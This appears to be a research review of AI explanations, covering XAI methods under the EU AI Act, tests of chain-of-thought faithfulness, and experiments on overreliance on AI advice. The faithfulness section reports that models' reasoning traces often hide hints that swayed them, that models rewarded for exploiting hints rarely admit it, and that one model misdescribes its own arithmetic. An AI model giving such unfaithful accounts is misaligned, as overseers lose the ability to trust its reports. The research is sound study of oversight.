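The last of these can be measured. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers about individuals. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. Whichever answer the applicant's data support, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. This figure assumes that the lender has the right data and no good reason to prefer one model over the rest. The lender could reply that most of its models gave a refusal. Still, an applicant would learn more from that split than from a list of input weights, and the lender can calculate it without explaining any of the models.

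The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Freiesleben and colleagues consider only decisions that are mistaken by the organisation's own standards, not objections to those standards. If Kenji's race changed the decision, he has grounds to complain however accurate the model is. They also ask what would justify reversing a decision, whereas Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to start a review. An odd counterfactual could easily provide that much evidence.

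### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not name any of these methods. Gyevnar and colleagues complained in 2023 that the proposed Act gave little guidance on how to certify that a system is transparent. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul tried to address this in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) by scoring ten methods against the Act's articles.

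They marked each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as leaving out irrelevant inputs, including all the relevant ones, giving similar explanations for similar cases, and being short. They then decided which properties each article requires and averaged the marks into a score between 0 and 1. For Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions, SHAP scored highest at 0.80, followed by Anchors at 0.68. LIME scored 0.40, largely because its random sampling can produce different explanations of the same case.

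An explanation under Article 86 should be short because an ordinary person will read it, while the technical documentation under Article 11 should be detailed and describe the whole model. A company could therefore need one method of explanation for its customers and another for its regulator.

The score would be unreliable as a pass mark. Sovrano and colleagues took initial estimates from ChatGPT and revised every one using the research literature. The marks only rank the ten methods against one another, and the researchers warn that the marks do not prove legal compliance. SHAP received full marks for including the right inputs and leaving out the wrong ones, yet it gives the refused applicant either income or the missed payment as the main reason, depending on the baseline. Even if SHAP describes the model well enough to deserve its marks, the applicant may not know what to put right.

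### Do language models report their real reasons?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and many people treat this reasoning trace as an explanation. The usual way to test whether a trace is faithful is to plant a hint:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
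3. If the model switches to C, check whether the trace mentions that the hint influenced it.

The faithfulness score is the number of traces that acknowledge the hint divided by the number of answers that switched. *CRoS* (2026) used only questions that the model had first answered correctly and hints that pointed to wrong answers, so that a switch was very likely due to the hint. Suppose a model gets 200 questions right, changes 50 of its answers after the hints, and acknowledges the hint in 20 of those cases, for a score of 40%. The other 150 questions are not counted, because there was no visible influence to report.

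Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a large test of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint, including answers hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so looking thorough is not evidence that a trace is faithful. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit it, but their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

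Young repeated the hint test in March 2026 on twelve models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and more than 41,000 runs. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7% of the hints that had changed its answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9%. A model's training method and family predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. The models acknowledged 35.5% of the hints that relied on consistency, compared with 53.9% of those that appealed to a wish to agree with the user.

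The best scores are much higher than those of 2025, but they depend partly on the scoring method. When Young applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited the model to agree with the user, two of the methods gave the same result barely more often than expected by chance.

Readers may also not see the part of the text that acknowledges a hint. Young's keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, examines this gap. A keyword search is crude, since a hint can be mentioned in a trace without any acknowledgment that it changed the answer. But the gap is large, and an applicant who received only the final answer would probably miss most of the acknowledgments in the trace.

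In other tests, researchers alter the trace itself, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to get the answer, and that models sometimes keep writing long after their answer is fixed. Traces may therefore be more trustworthy for a difficult tax calculation than for a quick judgment about a job applicant, which the model may not need written steps to make.

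In 2025, Anthropic researchers also examined the calculations inside a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the total and another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That is a good justification, because anyone can use it to confirm that 95 is right, but it is a false explanation of what the model did.

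Such direct inspection takes a lot of expert work, and researchers are trying to automate it. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) presents a detector called VERITAS, which translates a model's internal activity into words and compares it with the trace as the reasoning unfolds. It outperformed earlier detectors on two sets of test cases, but its developers advise using its results for diagnosis, not as the truth about the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out a more general problem with test cases, which is that researchers know whether an explanation is faithful only for particular tasks they have constructed. It adds that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve it on another.

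### What an authority could test today

The most reliable test is for interpretable models, where an inspector can recalculate the score from the formula and compare it with the letter. The only errors will then be mistakes in the software or the sampling.

Counterfactuals are almost as easy to verify, even for an opaque model. The inspector changes the inputs as the letter describes, runs the model again and sees whether the decision changes. If none of 300 randomly chosen letters contains a false statement, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the letters do. The organisation must also keep the model fixed, or an applicant who reaches 60,000 next year may face a different one. The test shows only that the counterfactuals are true, so a lender could still pass without ever mentioning that race affected its decisions.

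An authority could also set a pass mark for intelligibility. It could show a letter to 400 people and ask them to predict the decision in a new case. If those people resemble the ones who will receive the letters, the share who predict correctly will be accurate to within about five percentage points. Somebody still has to decide whether 70% is good enough. Persuasiveness would be just as easy to measure, by counting how many people accept the decision, but a high score could mean that mistakes are hard to notice in the letter.

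No one can give an error rate for attributions of an opaque model, because there is no independent record of the true reasons to compare them with. An inspector could test an attribution tool by building a small model with a secret penalty for certain postcodes and checking whether the tool finds it. This would catch some poor tools, but a tool that finds the planted penalty may still miss a subtler rule in the lender's model.

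Researchers have at least measured how much reasoning traces leave out. In Young's study, the traces omitted between about 10% and 60% of the influences the researchers knew about, and the choice of scoring method could change whether a model reached a pass mark. An authority could adapt the test to loans by changing only the postcode in a set of applications. Wherever the decision changed, it would check whether the trace mentioned the postcode. The changed decisions would be solid evidence that the postcode matters, and the inspector would have that evidence before reading any of the traces.

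## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong decisions?

An explanation can be true and easy to read and still make a loan officer more likely to accept a wrong decision. Researchers test for this by showing people similar cases with AI recommendations, adding an explanation to some of them, and comparing the decisions. In most of these experiments, explanations made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It is less certain that explanations made people accept more errors, and in one experiment they helped people catch errors.

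The total number of correct decisions can rise even when explanations lead people to accept more wrong recommendations. Suppose the invented lender's officers review 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Explanations lead them to accept eight more of the right ones and four more of the wrong ones. The officers make four more correct decisions overall, but they also miss four more errors. Researchers therefore look at right and wrong recommendations separately. The ideal, called appropriate reliance, is to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

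### Pricing used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none did it for a living. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. Three car experts had decided the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice.

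Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With explanations, they made about three more correct decisions in every 100, because they agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. The results show no sign that explanations helped people spot bad advice, but they do not rule out a moderate increase or decrease in overreliance.

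Another part of the experiment produced clearer evidence of harm. Half the participants saw two extra verdicts from the AI, one based on the photographs alone and one on the technical details alone. They accepted more of the right advice, but they also rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The extra verdicts had little effect on people's decisions unless the two agreed. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation that the AI was right, but the researchers had made its advice equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not.

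### Does more persuasive wording make things worse?

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. They recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether students had passed a class, from facts such as study time and absences, and the rest predicted whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

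The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the wording became more persuasive. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. People followed the AI more often with the neutral explanation, and apparently also with the persuasive one, though the evidence for this was less clear. The extreme version had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

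People who saw predictions without explanations followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. Explanations narrowed that gap, mainly because people followed more of the wrong predictions. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. The narrower gap would explain why people relied more on a fairly accurate system but gained nothing from doing so.

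The result for the neutral explanation matters most for regulation. A regulator could ban emotional or manipulative language in lenders' explanations, but even plain wording made people follow the AI more.

### Screening proposals with no certain answer

The experiment by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington is closer to real work. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 people to decide which of 48 proposals should go through to the next round of a health equity competition. The 48 came from 531 proposals submitted to MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. Of the participants, 72 were staff, judges or others connected with MIT Solve, and 156 were students or recent graduates.

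GPT-4, another OpenAI model, recommended passing 20 of the proposals and rejecting 28. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with the model's recommendations alone, or with the recommendations and the model's reasons for them. Evaluators had two and a half minutes for each proposal.

Evaluators regarded some of the competition's criteria as factual, such as whether the applicant had built a prototype, and others as matters of judgment, such as whether the proposal was worth an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often their decisions matched the model's recommendation, including when they had not seen it.

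| The model's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The explanations made a clear difference only when the model rejected a proposal on a matter of judgment. People working without AI disagreed with those rejections about three times out of four. The programme's own staff and judges were no better at resisting the explanations than the students.

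These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knows for certain which proposals deserved to advance. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the same researchers reported that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but that adding reasons did not improve their choices.

A 2026 version of the research compares the decisions with those of four human experts. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations alone improved people's decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that the experts would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that evaluators advanced fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected. So the reasons mostly made people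 harsher, which may suit an organisation more worried about wasting money than about missing a good idea. A benefits office that became harsher in the same way would wrongly refuse support to more people.

The researchers think the evaluators read the model's reasons instead of checking the proposal. Their records of mouse clicks only partly fit this idea. When the model rejected a proposal on factual grounds and gave its reasons, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Looking harder may have helped them find the model's mistakes, or they may have already disagreed and gone looking for evidence.

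### The "Persuasion Paradox" and its revision

In April 2026, researchers in Israel and the United States argued in a paper called "The Persuasion Paradox" that fluent explanations systematically increase people's confidence in AI and reliance on it. They revised the paper in August, dropping the word "persuasion" and concluding that no single kind of support works best everywhere, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The revised version, Cohen, Feng and colleagues' *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), reports three experiments that show why they changed their minds.

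In the smallest study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern. They answered each puzzle, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation did not improve it further (48.8%). Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation raised it slightly, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

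A larger experiment gave 100 students ten puzzles each, of which the AI answered six correctly. One group, which saw written explanations from a language model, accepted 84.2% of its right answers, but when it was wrong they found the correct answer only 16.2% of the time. Another group, which saw the probability an AI assigned to each option, accepted 75.8% of its right answers and corrected 37.5% of its wrong ones.

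That contrast attracted most of the attention, but each group had only 20 students, and the differences in how often the groups corrected errors fell just short of statistical significance. The two groups also received their answers from different AI systems. Overall accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% in every group that had AI help, including the one that saw only the AI's answers, and these differences were not significant either.

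The result reversed when 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT again answered 60% of the questions correctly. When students saw only its answers, they accepted 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. When they also saw written explanations, they accepted 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the 60% they would have scored by copying every answer.

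This is a strong counterexample to the view that fluent explanations only persuade. The students got better at both halves of the task, although they still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. They may have improved because they could compare a verbal argument directly with a verbal question, whereas for the visual puzzles they had to translate a description back into shapes. The researchers also used a different model for the logic questions, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the task and how much from better explanations.

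### Doctors, patients and skin lesions

Medical studies suggest that the reader's expertise matters too. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study, published in Nature Medicine in August, in which primary care physicians and laypeople looked at images of skin conditions with an AI's help. The study found that explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

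An earlier preprint by Xuhai Xu and colleagues describes two such experiments, with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. Explanations from a language model made laypeople more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced physicians benefited in both cases. If that pattern holds generally, an explanation could be safe in a clinic but risky in a phone app that gives the same advice directly to patients.

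Expertise does not reliably protect people from accepting wrong decisions, however. In a 2023 study in JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and asked them to judge the likely causes. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A reasonably good AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

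The researchers also built models with deliberate biases, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the highlighted images and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The images often highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which should have been a warning. The study is therefore stronger evidence that explanations failed as a safeguard than that they misled anyone.

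### Empty explanations and pooled results

An explanation may not need any content to gain people's trust. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a nutrition app on 30 people. Some received real reasons for its recommendations, some received "placebo" explanations with no real information, and some received none. People who saw placebos reported similar trust to those who saw real reasons. The experiment was small and measured what people said about the app, which may differ from what they would do with its advice.

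Larger reviews mostly agree with the individual experiments. In 2022, Max Schemmer and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions brought no detectable further improvement. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. An average like this can hide large differences between tasks, so explanations could still help on logic questions and do nothing for visual puzzles.

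In earlier studies, the AI was usually far more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it would raise their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, avoided this problem by using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The two together did better than either alone, but explanations helped no more than showing how confident the AI was. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), detailed explanations also barely changed people's reliance on the AI, while showing its confidence improved that reliance.

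Explanations can also make people reject AI advice for poor reasons. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people read short biographies and an AI predicted whether each subject was a teacher or a professor. Some explanations highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", and others highlighted gendered words, such as "he" and "she". People overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the gendered words were highlighted, apparently because they suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

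### Is it bad to accept more, if the AI is usually right?

A defender of explanations could reply that accepting more of an accurate system's outputs is good, even if people also accept a few more errors. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task, people accept 70% of both the right and the wrong outputs, and an explanation raises both rates to 80%. The table shows the results for 100 decisions.

| AI accuracy | Outputs people accept | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct decisions | Wrong outputs accepted |
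|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 63 | 3 | 66 | 7 |
| 90% | 80% | 72 | 2 | 74 | 8 |
| 40% | 70% | 28 | 18 | 46 | 42 |
| 40% | 80% | 32 | 12 | 44 | 48 |

With the accurate system, the explanation leads to eight more correct decisions and one more accepted error. With the inaccurate system, it leads to two fewer correct decisions and six more accepted errors. The explanation is equally persuasive in both cases, so whether it helps depends only on the system's accuracy.

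The general rule for a yes-or-no task is:

Change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

If explanations increase acceptance of right and wrong outputs by the same amount, they raise accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time. In the used-car experiment, the system was right 75% of the time, and explanations raised acceptance of right outputs by 4.7 percentage points and of wrong ones by 2.3. Weighted by how often the system was right and wrong, these changes give a gain in accuracy of about 2.9 points.

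So the reply is correct about accuracy, but every mistake lowers accuracy by the same amount, however harmful it is. With the 90% system, the explanation leads people to accept nine more right outputs and one more wrong one. This is worthwhile unless accepting a wrong output does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In Robbins's example of software that checks moles, accepting a mistaken all-clear could easily be more than nine times as bad as having an unnecessary biopsy.

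A system can also have a good overall record but do badly for one group of people. If it is right 90% of the time overall but only 40% of the time for applicants with irregular incomes, the same explanation raises overall accuracy but lowers it for those applicants. The lender would see only the improvement unless it measured accuracy for that group separately.

People who accept every output of the 90% system are right 90% of the time, far better than 74%. If an explanation helps only by making people agree more, the organisation could gain more by removing the reviewer. Participants in the used-car experiment were right between 61.8% and 66.9% of the time, depending on what they saw, but would have scored 75% by always agreeing with the AI. They overruled it in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

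In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues against human oversight of this kind. He says that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they are least likely to follow an AI's advice when it would help them most. He recommends that decision-makers who know this about themselves commit in advance to deferring to the AI.

That advice makes sense only where someone has shown that the AI is more accurate than people on the kind of case at hand. A lender that never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid cannot fully show this. Reviewers are also often there to catch rare, serious errors, and average accuracy is a poor guide to those. Keeping reviewers alert for such errors is hard. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that motivating people to oversee an AI becomes more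 difficult and expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. An explanation that makes each output look sensible could add to the problem, since the reviewer already expects the output to be right.

### Decisions that no person reviews

In all these experiments, people see an AI's advice and then decide for themselves. If a system decides alone, every output takes effect whether or not an explanation persuades anyone. The findings on overreliance therefore give no reason to think that requiring explanations would make a fully automated system less accurate. Asking for reasons could still change the system's output. In the MIT Solve experiment, GPT-4 wrote its reasoning before scoring each proposal, and Lane and colleagues note that this text influenced the score.

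The explanation may still affect people who read it later, such as refused loan applicants. Applicants should be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments, because they want the decision to be wrong and may have information the system lacks, such as their true income. But they see only one case, and an appeal takes time and effort. None of the experiments measured whether a convincing explanation makes people drop an appeal they would have won. Metikoš's worry that explanations act as a sedative is plausible, but these studies neither confirm nor refute it. The placebo experiment comes closest to testing it, because its participants judged advice about their own diets, though they had not lost anything.

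An authority that approves a system in advance is more like the evaluators. It might read a few hundred sample explanations and find them sensible even if many of the decisions are wrong. The consequences would be greater than in any of the experiments, because one mistaken approval affects everyone whose case the system later decides. But an authority has weeks instead of minutes, and it can ask for test cases with known answers, which a reviewer handling live cases doesn't have. The percentages from a timed experiment with students may therefore not apply to professional inspectors.

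Replacing the human reviewer with another AI might not avoid the problem. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that convincing explanations of wrong answers misled both people and language models acting as evaluators. The explanations an AI reviewer reads may also be incomplete. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and Kemal (2026) tested language models that make recommendations within larger automated systems. They changed one fact at a time to see how often each change altered the output. In 57.6% of the responses, the model left out a fact that mattered more than one it cited.

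The experiments are more informative about whether to have a human reviewer at all. In the puzzle experiment, students who made every decision were right 60.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI had decided whenever it strongly preferred one option and the students had decided the rest. They based this on the same students' answers and did not test it on new ones. On the logic questions, by contrast, students who read explanations beat the AI by 12.5 points, so letting the AI decide alone would have made the results worse. The researchers had selected the questions to make the AI wrong 40% of the time, so an organisation would need to run its own comparison on ordinary cases.

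The findings apply most directly to an arrangement that many laws encourage, in which a system recommends a decision and a person approves it, so the decision no longer counts as fully automated. The people pricing used cars accepted about 60% of the wrong advice, with or without an explanation. If an official did the same with benefit claims, most of the system's errors would still take effect, and the official would add others by overruling correct recommendations.

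## Which explanations help people catch errors?

Written explanations helped students catch errors in logic questions, but a similar format did not help with visual puzzles. Some researchers think such differences arise because an explanation helps people catch errors when checking it takes much less effort than working out the answer themselves.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested which one was real. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

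In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route made no detectable difference. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the drawn route accepted fewer wrong suggestions, because checking whether a line crosses a wall is much faster than searching the whole maze. People who received the route as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which are slow to trace, accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation.

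In a small follow-up, the line changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, which depends on how much effort checking takes and how much people gain from it.

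Mazes suit this theory unusually well because the researchers made sure every wrong answer contained a visible sign of the error. A loan officer who reads that a missed payment "counted most" has no such sign to look for.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the more general claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. The paper sorts 29 earlier results by whether the explanations allowed this. In all five cases where the explanations did, including mazes and trivia questions, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases, people working with the AI did not outperform both, and in the remaining three they did so even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because Fok and Weld were sorting results that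 had already been published.

Highlighting parts of a text can help people catch an AI's errors on one task but not on another. If an AI highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, a reader can confirm the answer at a glance. If it highlights the enthusiastic phrases in a film review and concludes that the critic liked the film, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, which may call the film terrible.

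Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability to someone reviewing a single decision. For example, a language model's false account of how it did a sum can still let a reader confirm the answer. But a job applicant who suspects discrimination needs a faithful explanation, because an unfaithful one could leave out the role of race. A rule designed to help reviewers might therefore allow explanations that are useless to the people affected.

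### Laborious tasks and uncertain ones

Explanations can help less as a task gets harder. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to work out someone's profession from a short biography, with an AI's help. About half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. On easy cases, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but this benefit shrank as the cases got harder and disappeared for the hardest. The trend was statistically significant, although separate comparisons at each level of difficulty were not.

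The biography and maze tasks are hard in different ways, which could explain why their results look opposite. A large maze takes a lot of work but has one clear solution. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but the reader may finish unsure and so have nothing to compare the AI's answer with.

Many of the decisions that worry legislators are more like the ambiguous biographies. Nobody can confirm today whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the loan officer should have accepted one prediction and rejected the other, though nobody could have known which to reject. Fok and Weld would prefer to judge officers by whether they defer to the AI when it is more likely to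 be right than they are.

A loan officer can still check the facts behind a forecast. If an explanation showed the income of 36,000 next to the applicant's payslip, the officer would spot the clerk's typing error in seconds. The same explanation would be much less help in discovering that the lender's model underestimates how often people with irregular incomes repay.

### Sources and evidence

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, but readers often cannot check those reasons without looking elsewhere. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to sources help. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, choosing questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, and showed them answers from a fictional AI. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation,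 three links, both or neither. The explanations were really justifications, because they argued that the answer was right and did not claim to show how the model had reached it.

The last column of the table averages the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of wrong ones that they rejected.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
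|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When people saw both explanations and sources, they accepted almost as many wrong answers as when they saw neither.

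When no sources were given, people rated justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). An explanation also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65.3% to 27.6%. This is a bad sign for oversight because a reviewer who has no questions is unlikely to find the mistake.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. Those who opened a link also took about twice as long over each question. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike many AI citations.

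Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures (213 million for Brazil, 430 million for the continent) that make the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had this flaw, so the particular questions may account for some of the difference. But the result fits the theory about checking, because a reader can spot a contradiction without looking anything up.

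People seem to use evidence more when it is easier to reach. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), participants could click to open two documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, whereas Kim and colleagues found that people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases.

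Participants used 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure, but participants who got one opened all the evidence only 55% or 57% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 83% for those without one. Some apparently read the explanation instead of the documents.

The figure for wrong verdicts is low partly because participants could choose to "do more research" instead of settling on an answer. Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment does not show how much the evidence helped. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis by one of the researchers, reprints the study without adding data.

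For checking facts, it may be better to require evidence than an explanation. A regulator could make the lender show its officers the payslip and the payment record beside each recommended refusal. The lender could do this even if nobody understood its model.

### Arguments for and against

A one-sided explanation leaves the reader to think of the objections. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried supplying those objections. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, which few of the participants could solve unaided. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

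| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw traces were correct 60.4% of the time overall, the same as people who saw arguments for and against. The summaries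 raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

The groups were also small. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven answers, which could easily be chance. Giving both sides is promising, since reviewers can use a good objection to decide where to look, but this experiment does not show that it works.

The participants' opinions were a poor guide to which format helped them. They said 83.0% of the time that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace, although another model had written the argument after the AI answered. When people found a trace helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers to be right, and their judgments were correct only 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, their judgments were correct 66.7% of the time. An authority that relied on user satisfaction could approve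 the wrong format.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An organisation can also choose when reviewers see the AI's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. Some had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

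Taken together, these three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but they did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs also made people accept fewer correct suggestions.

Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's answer loses most of the time the AI could save. Suppose a loan officer needs ten minutes to judge a file unaided and two minutes to check a good explanation. Thirty files would take at least five hours if the officer decided first, and one hour otherwise. An officer who resents the procedure might also enter a careless first answer to see the AI's. A lender could lose less time by requiring a first decision only in a random sample of cases, which would also show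 how accurate its officers are without help.

### Reviewers who know what to look for

Expertise can make an explanation easier to check, which may be why explanations of wrong advice about skin conditions helped experienced physicians but misled laypeople. If an explanation cites a mole's irregular border, a physician can look at the image and judge whether the border is worrying, while a layperson looking at the same image may not know what counts as irregular.

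The highlighted X-rays did little to protect hospital clinicians from biased models. They were harder to check because a highlight shows where the model found something but does not state a medical claim that the clinician can test.

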